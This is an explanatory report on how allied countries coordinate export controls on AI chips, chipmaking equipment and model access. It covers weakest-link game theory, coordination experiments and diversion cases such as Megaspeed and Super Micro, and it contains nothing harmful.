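# Weakest-link problems in coordinating AI chip and model-access controls among allied countries

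## What is being controlled, and which countries control it?

An export control is a rule that requires a company to get a government licence before sending a listed good, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used such rules to limit China's access to the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, have added their own rules on chipmaking machines. No single country makes everything an AI system needs, so a buyer that one government blocks can look for an equivalent elsewhere. If it finds one, everyone's protection falls towards the level provided by the country with the weakest controls. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

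### Chips, rented computing power and models

AI chips are processors that do many multiplications at once, and developers train large models on thousands of them running together. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast memory, built in stacks and placed beside the processor to keep the model's numbers close to it. A country that cannot buy the finished chip may try to make it, so the controls also cover HBM, chip-design software and chipmaking machines. Lithography systems, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, are the most important of these machines.

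A customer can also use chips without owning them. A company in Shanghai can rent time on servers in Malaysia and send its work over a network, without any chip crossing a border. US rules dealt with this remote access only patchily until November 2026, when a rule on data centres took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, presented the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round the chip controls through third countries (BIS, 2026).

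AI models are the hardest of these things to control. A developer can keep a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. US export law does not cover published software, so it does not control these "open weights". In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration never applied it, and BIS formally removed it in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US control list now has no entry specifically for model weights.

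### Who holds which step

*Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has over 65% of the world market. A region with that share may still contain several rival firms, so regional market share doesn't show how many suppliers a buyer could turn to.

| Step | Main holders | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | United States (Nvidia, AMD); China (Huawei) | Several, with Nvidia well ahead |
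| Chip-design software | United States (Synopsys); Europe (Siemens) | A few |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | One for the most advanced type |
| Other machines, pure materials | Japan, United States | Several |
| Fabrication of processors | Taiwan (TSMC) | One far ahead of the rest |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung); United States (Micron) | Three outside China |
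| Cloud and data centres | US companies; sites in many countries | Many |
| AI models | United States, China, others | Many |

ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so the Dutch government can keep them out of China on its own. ASML and Japan's Nikon both sell the older deep ultraviolet machines. TSMC fabricates the processors that Nvidia and AMD design. Samsung and Intel also have advanced production lines, but neither could soon take over TSMC's volume. Elcano says packaging and testing, the last stage of manufacture, take place mainly in China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico. That description fits ordinary chips better than AI chips, whose processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are mostly packaged together in Taiwan.

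American companies design all the best AI chips, but China has its own suppliers. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese makers will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Keeping foreign chips out raises the domestic share even if domestic chips get no better, so a higher share isn't necessarily a sign of technical progress.

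Data centres are the most scattered step. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing, but any operator with chips and electricity can rent out computing power. Elcano describes data centres in Malaysia and Singapore with Chinese investment. In November 2025 the United States approved advanced chips for two Gulf companies, Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026).

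In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) concludes from this geography that the United States cannot slow China substantially without the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment. The table supports this conclusion for equipment and memory, but less so for data centres, where many of the countries that matter are not US allies.

### How an export control works

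US export law covers everything inside the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, and some foreign-made goods, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A firm in Singapore that wants to send a US-made machine on to China may therefore need a US licence for that shipment, which the regulations call a re-export. Dutch and Japanese exporters must also comply with their own governments' control lists.

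The control list describes goods by their technical features and specifies which destinations require a licence for each entry. AI chips are listed under entry 3A090 on the US list. Many governments base their lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of about forty states. Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends largely on the policy officials follow when they review applications. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) set a presumption of denial for AI chips going to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. It set a presumption of approval for most other destinations that required a licence.

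An item that can otherwise be sent to a country without a licence may still need one because of who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign companies and people that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy, including the Chinese technology company Huawei. A broader end-user rule requires a licence to supply AI chips to any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this rule, in force since November 2023, applies wherever the company operates. The rule therefore treats a Beijing company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur as Chinese.

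The Entity List is weaker on this point because a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that the list does not name. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed entities. Two months later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the change. The Congressional Research Service reports that the suspension is part of a tariff deal with China and now runs to 10 January 2027.

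End-use rules apply based on how the buyer will use the item. The first chip controls, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered certain items bound for a supercomputer in China. Such rules often depend on what the exporter knows, or has reason to know, about the buyer's plans.

Two further rules decide when foreign-made goods come under US law. Under the de minimis rule, BIS does not regulate a foreign-made product bound for most destinations, including China, if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran, the limit is 10%. A $10 million machine containing $2 million of controlled American parts (20%) could therefore go to China without a US licence, but not to Iran. For chipmaking, the exceptions matter more than the rule. Since December 2024, certain chipmaking machines bound for China have come under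 US law if they contain even one American chip. For one class of machine, the de minimis limit also drops to zero unless the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list.

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers certain foreign goods made with specified US technology or software, or in plants that depend on them, whatever parts the goods contain. In 2020 BIS widened the rule against Huawei, so that a foundry in Taiwan using American machines to make Huawei's chips needed a US licence even if the chips had no American parts. The rule matters for American designs too, since an Nvidia processor made in TSMC's factory can be shipped from Taiwan to its buyer without entering the United States. The version for AI chips applies to every destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope in November 2026.

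### How US law measures a chip

The list entry for AI chips turns on a number called total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

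NVIDIA advertises that the H100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. According to a footnote in the H100 datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), the speed without sparsity is half as high, and the law uses this lower speed. Half of 1,979 is about 989, and multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The 8-bit speed gives the same TPP because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

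The strictest part of the entry covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 scores more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's circuitry in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so it is covered too. Without the density test, a buyer could match the performance of one large chip by combining several small ones.

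TPP doesn't account for memory, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for some sales to China in January 2026, therefore limits both TPP (below 21,000) and memory bandwidth (below 6,500 gigabytes a second). Nvidia's H200 is under both limits. It has the same processing power as the H100, and so the same TPP of about 15,800, but has more and faster memory.

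### Turning points, 2022 to 2026

Most of these dates come from the rules themselves and from the Congressional Research Service.

- October 2022: BIS restricts advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputer uses in China.
- 2023: Japan and the Netherlands tighten their own equipment controls after talks with Washington.
- October 2023: BIS rewrites the chip thresholds around TPP and performance density.
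- December 2024: BIS adds HBM and more equipment, widens the FDPR and puts 140 more names on the Entity List.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme.
- May 2025: BIS says it will rescind that rule and does not apply it.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.
- January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
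- April 2026: members of Congress introduce a bill to tighten equipment controls and bring the Netherlands and Japan into line, as described in FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026).
- November 2026: the remote-access rule takes effect, with new licence requirements for chips going to five countries.

### What the controls are for, and China's objection

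The US government has justified its controls on military grounds from the start. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, which draws on commercial technology for defence. In 2023 it argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could help China design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. The Dutch and Japanese governments also gave security reasons for their 2023 equipment rules, but neither named China as the target.

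The controls have a second aim, which the Congressional Research Service describes as keeping the US lead in chips and AI while slowing China's development of rival capabilities. By January 2026 this had become the main aim. BIS justified its new policy on H200-class chips by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI, and capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume shipped to US customers. Under the December announcement, Nvidia was also to pay the US government for permission to sell, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Elcano interprets the policy as an attempt to keep China six to 18 months behind while using sales of older chips to fund the next generation. The two aims can lead to different judgements of the same shipment. An H200 in a Chinese data centre is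 a failure if the aim is to deny China powerful military computing, but it may be acceptable if the aim is to stay a generation ahead.

China's government rejects the security argument. In December 2022 it opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and its commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the definition of national security, abusing export controls and disrupting global supply chains. Chinese officials say the real purpose is to hold back China's economy and preserve American dominance in technology. The United States replied that the WTO is not the place to judge national security matters. China's charge about US motives is hard to dismiss outright because US policy openly includes a commercial lead among its goals. But the military concern does not depend on that goal, since weapons laboratories can use the same chips as software companies.

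## When does one country's gap undo another's control?

Allies that want to keep advanced chips from the same military programme all benefit if they succeed, even those that did nothing to help. Economists call such a benefit a public good. How much the allies benefit depends on how their separate efforts combine, and that differs between chips, chipmaking machines and downloadable models.

### Minimum, sum and maximum

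The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983. If the members of a group contribute amounts x₁, x₂ and so on, the amount X that everyone enjoys may be:

- the sum of the contributions, as when neighbours pay into a fund for street lights;
- the minimum, or weakest link, as when farmers on an island each build the sea wall in front of their own land and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch;
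- the maximum, or best shot, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine and everyone uses the best one.

The sum and the minimum are two ends of a scale. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the 1983 paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. If three allies contribute 2, 5 and 9 and every weight is 1, the total is 16. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the others have 0, the total is 2. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 give 6.3.

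Economists now call the cases in between "weaker-link", and Richard Cornes developed a model of them in 1993. Effort above the lowest level still helps, but each further increase helps less. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, applied the idea to countries trying to keep out foreign pests.

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, showed that the two cases lead to different behaviour. They wrote the total as

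G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

where the g's are contributions, the β's are weights, and ρ sets how well one member's effort can replace another's. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted sum, and as ρ falls far below zero it approaches the minimum. For values of ρ below 1, and under standard assumptions about preferences, they proved that the group has exactly one equilibrium, a set of choices that no member would gain by changing alone.

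In the pure weakest-link case, no member gains by contributing more than the lowest contributor, so members match each other. Any common level from zero up to what the least keen member would choose for itself is an equilibrium. All members would be better off at the top of that range, but a group that starts near the bottom can stay there.

### Which case fits export controls?

It depends on whether the barred buyer can choose between suppliers or needs all of them. A chipmaker can buy a deep ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML in the Netherlands or Nikon in Japan. If one company refuses and the other sells a good enough machine, the refusal achieves little. The combined controls on these machines are therefore only about as strong as the weaker of the Dutch and Japanese controls.

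But a company that wants to make its own AI chips also needs design software, high-bandwidth memory and many other inputs. If every supplier of one input refuses to sell, the company can't make the chips, even if the other suppliers sell freely. So the strongest control at any step of production determines the outcome, as in the best-shot case. This is why Dutch control of extreme ultraviolet machines is so valuable. It protects less if the company can import finished chips, because the company doesn't need the machines.

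The pure weakest-link case also assumes that one open supplier can meet the buyer's whole demand. That is true of published model weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Chip factories have limited capacity, so an open supplier may meet only part of the demand. Closing one more source can then still leave the buyer with fewer chips. Chip controls are therefore usually closer to a weaker-link problem, though they approach the pure weakest-link case when the open supplier has a lot of spare capacity.

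### Three conditions for a gap to cancel a control

Backfill occurs when a supplier in one country makes a sale that another country has forbidden its own suppliers to make. It fully cancels a control only if the substitute is close enough in quality, its supplier can expand supply, and the controlling country cannot cut that supplier off.

US export law contains a similar test for controls imposed on national security grounds. Under BIS's *§ 768.2 Foreign availability described*, an item has "foreign availability" if it is comparable in quality to the controlled one and the target country can get enough of it from non-US sources to make the control ineffective. BIS also counts an item as available if the target country makes it at home, a gap that the allies can't close even if they all agree.

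What counts as comparable quality depends on what the buyer wants to do. A slower chip may be good enough to run a small model but too slow to train a large one. Similarly, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) argue in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that the threat to withhold ASML's lithography equipment is powerful only to the extent that China cannot buy or build close substitutes.

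An open supplier can serve a new buyer by making more goods or by redirecting goods from existing customers. Making more can take years if it requires a new factory. Redirecting goods is quicker and can cause little disruption, because the country that imposed the control has lost a customer and can sell its spare goods to the customers the open supplier drops.

The third condition fails if the open supplier depends on the controlling country for designs, machines or the chips themselves. The foreign direct product rule uses this dependence to bring foreign factories under US law. The controlling country can also press the supplier's government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger note in separate work that the United States and China pressure both foreign firms and foreign governments. But the supplier may gamble that a threat to cut it off is empty, because the controlling country would lose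 a customer. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a government with many such relationships has a reason to follow through anyway, because other suppliers are watching.

### Three suppliers and one barred buyer

Suppose countries A, B and C can supply 60, 30 and 10 thousand equivalent AI chips a year, and a barred buyer wants 20 thousand. If only A imposes a control, the buyer still gets all 20 thousand by buying from B, and the customers that B drops buy from A instead.

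If B joins A, only C still sells. If C can expand, the buyer still gets its 20 thousand, and the two controls only move the sale to C. Otherwise, the buyer gets at most 10 thousand, and that many only if C drops all its other customers.

The buyer does worse still if C has no chip factory and imports its chips from A on condition that it does not pass them on. The buyer then gets only what someone in C is willing to divert, and A can cut the next shipment if it finds out. Such diversion happens, but it is slower and riskier than an open sale.

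C has a tenth of world supply throughout, and whether that is enough to matter depends on how many chips the buyer wants. A weapons laboratory that wants 2,000 chips can get them all from C without any expansion in supply, while a company planning a data centre with 100,000 chips could get no more than a tenth of them there.

The example also shows how A's choice depends on B's. When C cannot expand, a control by A or B alone keeps no chips from the buyer, but controls by both keep back at least 10,000.

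### A game between two allies

Two allies must each decide whether to control a chip or stay open. If both control it, each gets a security benefit worth 10. Controlling costs an ally 4, mostly in lost sales. Any gap reduces the security benefit to zero for both. An ally that stays open while the other controls also gains extra sales worth g. Each cell shows the first ally's result and then the second's:

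| | Second ally controls | Second ally stays open |
|---|---|---|
| **First ally controls** | 6, 6 | −4, g |
| **First ally stays open** | g, −4 | 0, 0 |

With g = 3, each ally does better by doing what it expects its partner to do. If the partner controls, an ally gets 6 by controlling and 3 by staying open. If the partner stays open, it gets −4 by controlling and 0 by staying open. Both allies controlling and both staying open are therefore equilibria. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side is willing to do its part if it can be sure the other will.

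If p is the probability that a government's partner imposes controls, imposing controls is worth 10p − 4 on average to that government and staying open is worth 3p. Imposing controls is the better choice when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Two governments that both want joint controls can fail to get them because each thinks the other has only a 50% chance of following through. One of them can solve the problem by going first, provided it does so publicly and can't easily reverse the decision. Its partner then gets 6 from imposing controls and 3 from staying open, so it follows.

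When g = 8, each ally does better by staying open, whatever its partner does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the partner imposes controls, and 0 instead of −4 if the partner stays open. Both therefore stay open and get 0, although they would get 6 each if both imposed controls. Trusting the partner to impose controls is no longer enough to prevent this. Going first doesn't help either, because the partner would then stay open and get 8.

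Compensation for controlling, or a penalty for staying open, can change this if it is worth more than 2. An amount between 2 and 4 only restores the assurance game. At 3, for instance, an ally will control only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to do the same. Above 4, each ally controls whatever it expects the other to do. Money and trust can therefore partly replace each other, so a government that can't inspire much trust will have to pay more.

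The allies can have different values of g. If one has g = 3 and the other g = 8, the first could pay the second 2.5 to join and still keep 3.5, more than the 3 it would get by staying open alone or the zero it would get if neither controlled. Hirshleifer found something similar for contributions of varying size. The member less willing to contribute sets the level. A higher level would be efficient, but it would leave that member worse off unless someone paid it. Park recommends that the United States offset the costs of its AI controls for allied economies, which bear them unevenly.

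The result depends heavily on the assumption that any gap destroys the whole benefit. Suppose instead that one ally's control still gives both of them half the security benefit, worth 5. With g = 3, an ally whose partner controls now gets 8 by staying open and 6 by joining. An ally whose partner stays open gets 1 by controlling alone and 0 by doing nothing. Each ally therefore prefers that the other control alone. When a gap destroys only part of the benefit, one ally's control is more useful by itself, but the second ally also has a reason to free-ride.

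In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be lowest when the smallest contribution determined the total supply of the public good and highest when the largest did. Their laboratory experiments, in which players moved one after another, strongly confirmed both predictions.

### What happens when people play it

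The best-known test of the assurance problem comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They put 14 to 16 students in a group and asked each to choose an "effort" from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. According to Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, each round paid

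$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. The experimenters announced the lowest effort after each round, and the same group played again.

A group that could sign a contract would have agreed that everyone should choose 7. Without a contract, the students' first-round choices varied widely and then fell, and within ten rounds 72% of them were choosing the lowest effort.

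The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, which made choosing 7 risk-free. In the first round 84% of the students chose it, and by the fifth 96% did. When the cost returned, effort fell again, and within five rounds 84% had dropped to the lowest level. The students understood the game well enough to pick 7 when it was safe, but they doubted one another, and a period of near-perfect cooperation did not change that. This suggests that temporary compensation could bring allies into export controls without keeping them there once the payments stop.

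Pairs did far better. When the same two students played together throughout, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed the partners every round, choices drifted without a clear trend. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collected results from several studies of this game and sorted them by group size:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 in round five | Lowest effort was 1 in round five |
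|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (fixed pairs) | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Much of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of doing its part. The chance that all of a member's partners do theirs is 90% with one partner, 59% with five, and 53% with six. In the two-ally game with g = 3, an ally needed that chance to be at least about 57%. If the payoffs stay the same and any one gap still ruins the control, a group of seven falls below that threshold even though each member is 90% reliable.

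The number of suppliers at the step in question is what matters for chip controls. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. The civil goods with nuclear uses that an international export-control group covers have 6 to 59 manufacturers per item. Lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory therefore resemble the small groups in Weber's table, while data centres, which exist in dozens of countries, resemble the large ones.

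Weber also tested whether a large group can succeed if it starts small. In all five groups that began with 12 students, the lowest effort fell to 1. In nine other sessions, a pair played first and the rest joined later, nearly always one at a time, after watching all the earlier results. Three of these groups kept a lowest effort of 7 as they grew to 12 members, and three others had fallen to 1 by then. In three further sessions, newcomers joined without having seen the earlier results, and all three groups ended at 1.

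Weber's results mildly support building a coalition from a core of two or three suppliers and letting later members see the core's record. However, there were only nine sessions, and slow growth failed in three of them. Weber adds that the results offer no method for rescuing a large group already stuck at the lowest level of coordination.

Governments also differ from students playing for small sums. They can negotiate, sign agreements and inspect each other's customs records, which should make trust easier. But Weber reports that large groups in the laboratory still struggle to coordinate even when members can communicate. Governments may also lose billions in sales, and some allies probably face something more like g = 8. In the minimum-effort game, by contrast, a student never gains by choosing a lower number when everyone else chooses 7. The large groups collapsed anyway, which shows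 that coordination can fail even among people who all want the same outcome.

### The last few per cent of supply

So far each gap has either been open or shut. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, worked out how a coalition's power over a target changes as the coalition controls more of an input. Their measure of power is what the target loses if the coalition cuts it off, which is also the most the coalition can make it give up by threatening to do so. If the coalition withholds a share ω of what the target spends on foreign versions of the input, the price of the whole basket of foreign versions rises by a factor of

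(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the target can replace one country's version with another's. The authors use σ = 6 for goods. The results for that value and for a harder-to-replace input with σ = 3 are:

| Share withheld | Price rise, σ = 6 | Price rise, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 58% |
| 85% | 46% | 158% |
| 90% | 58% | 216% |
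| 95% | 82% | 347% |
| 99% | 151% | 900% |

The countries' power to raise a barred buyer's price grows slowly at first and then very fast as they close off more of its supply. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example used to divide its spending 60, 30 and 10 between A, B and C, and σ is 6. A alone can raise the price by 20% by refusing to sell, and A and B together can raise it by 58%. If C then closed nine-tenths of its sales, the total rise would be 151%, so closing those last nine points of supply adds more to the price than closing the first ninety.

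The same calculation makes the last holdout valuable, so its government can ask for a great deal in return for joining. It also gives a target facing a nearly complete coalition a strong reason to build a second source, since even a modest one could let it escape much of the pressure.

The paper's main evidence is about finance. It uses 2019 data to compare the United States acting alone with a coalition that includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The coalition often controls more than 80% or 90% of the foreign financial services that a country buys. Singapore is one of the main suppliers outside it, and in the paper's calculations, US power would grow considerably if Singapore joined.

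The model assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell the target as much as it wants at the old price. AI chip suppliers often can't, and scarcity would then raise the price more than the formula implies. The formula above also leaves out the target's own industry. The full version includes it and shows a smaller loss for a country that can fall back on domestic production, as China increasingly can. If the substitutes are nearly identical, σ is very large, and even a coalition with 90% of the market has little power as long as the suppliers of the other 10% can expand.

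### Do leaky controls still work?

A control that fails to stop every sale may still make the barred buyer pay more and wait longer. In their 2025 model, Clayton and colleagues treat a control as a price increase instead of a ban when a government can get only some sellers to comply, because the target has to find other sellers. If middlemen add 25% to the price of a chip, a buyer with a fixed budget gets a fifth fewer chips. If the chips arrive a year late, the buyer loses a year of computing, and rivals may already be using the next generation.

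US law also allows for partial success. BIS defines a control as ineffective only when keeping it "would not restrict the availability" of militarily significant items to the target country. A control that cuts the buyer's supply from 20,000 chips to 10,000 does restrict availability.

The objection is sound whenever one of the three conditions fails. If C cannot expand, the buyer has to outbid C's other customers. If C depends on A, the buyer has to pay someone to risk being caught. When all three conditions hold, the buyer switches to an equally good and plentiful product at almost no extra cost. For published model weights, the extra cost is practically zero from the day they appear. None of these models provides a figure for the extra cost of AI chips, which depends on resellers' actual prices and delivery times.

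Making chips more expensive for a rival helps a government that wants to stay ahead in large-scale AI, because the rival ends up with fewer of them. It does little to keep a weapons laboratory from getting 2,000 chips, because the laboratory will pay the mark-up.

The value of any delay also depends on what the target does with the time. Clayton and colleagues point out that threats to cut off a good lose power in advance, because countries that expect to lose access start making it themselves. Under a leaky control, the buyer gets that warning but can still import chips while it develops its own, and every sale diverted to an outside supplier helps pay for that supplier's next factory.

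## How do restricted chips reach China through other countries?

Brokers in China sell banned servers for well above the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes two cases from press investigations. One broker resold about $50 million of servers for $103 million, and another resold $180 million of servers for $230 million. At those prices, a buyer with a fixed budget gets between a fifth and a half fewer chips than it would in an open market. Many buyers still pay, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

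### The route of a diverted chip

Diversion, the movement of a controlled item from its permitted destination to a forbidden one, usually starts with an ordinary sale. A company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand orders servers containing Nvidia chips from a manufacturer such as Dell or Super Micro. Before BIS imposed a licence requirement for these countries in November 2026, the seller generally needed a US licence only if the buyer was headquartered in China or had a Chinese parent company.

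The buyer has to hide who the servers are for. On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors accused Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao of using his companies as a front to place orders for the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to CNA's *Chinese national faces charges in US over illegal Nvidia chip shipments* (2026).

The servers are then shipped onward, often more than once. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* describes goods passing through several countries and front companies, with doctored export papers and misleading labels. In a Singapore case that Chua (2026) covered in *Nvidia chips case*, Dell and Super Micro servers went first to local companies and then to Malaysia.

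Once the chips are in China, selling them is legal. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising online, and sellers told the New York Times of orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time. AI companies may also be able to rent chips instead of buying them. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. A drone distributor owns the servers and got them from an arm of an online alcohol seller. Moonshot disputes the documents, as Grunewald (2026) notes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Chinese universities and research institutions likely also acquire chips directly, according to C4ADS (2026), a US group that investigates illicit networks.

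### What each government can see and punish

| Government | What it can see | What it can punish |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Sales by American companies; foreign sites, with local help | Export violations, smuggling, conspiracy |
| Singapore | Local companies, their bank accounts, goods in its ports | Lying to a supplier, laundering the proceeds |
| Malaysia | Customs declarations and permit applications | False declarations, shipping US AI chips without a permit |
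| China | Arrivals at customs, resale on its market | Little, since resale is legal there |

No single government sees the whole route. US investigators can find out what an American company shipped to Singapore, but when they visited Megaspeed's premises, they went with Singaporean officers. Suspects can also stay in a country that won't extradite them.

The offences differ too. Singapore's prosecutors have charged people with deceiving the companies that supplied the servers, so they need to prove that the defendants lied about the buyer or the destination, but not that a chip reached China. A conviction therefore wouldn't by itself show that one did.

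### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which began business in 2023, rents Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. These rentals were generally legal, but US officials suspect that some of the hardware itself went to China.

Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, says Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, without giving a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

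The missing 50,000 chips are therefore only a reason for suspicion, since servers can sit uncounted in a warehouse. But Nvidia's later assurance is not independent evidence, because the company was checking one of its own large customers.

According to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), the US investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed that month and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

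The indictment of Shao is the most direct public link between Megaspeed and diversion. It alleges that he financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated shipments to China. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, and investigations continue (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). Malaysia is looking into whether a Megaspeed subsidiary there re-exported AI hardware (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

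Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Caro recounts in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). He also told Congress that he had seen no evidence against Megaspeed.

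### Super Micro and the other cases

Shao's indictment extends the largest US prosecution so far. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server manufacturer: a co-founder, a former sales manager and a former contractor. Prosecutors now allege that the co-founder, the sales manager and Shao conspired to divert more than $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

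How much reached China is less clear. Epoch AI notes that the March indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all shipped in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that the recipient company couldn't have stored or used all the servers it received, and that most went on to China. Grunewald makes a similar point about OBON, a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Running them would take over 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred in total.

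| Case | Allegation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (US) | Over $2.5 billion of servers diverted | Contractor pleaded guilty in October; co-founder denies the charges and awaits trial; two defendants at large; company not charged |
| Megaspeed (US, Singapore, Malaysia) | Chips shipped to China | Investigations open; company not charged |
| Hao Global (US) | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Plea deal |
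| Server fraud (Singapore) | False statements to server suppliers | Charges against five people and four firms |
| Airport seizure (Malaysia) | 30 servers moving without a permit | Goods seized |

Between President Trump's return to office and mid-November 2026, the United States charged 17 people in six investigations. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) found the same use of shell companies and false paperwork in four of the federal cases.

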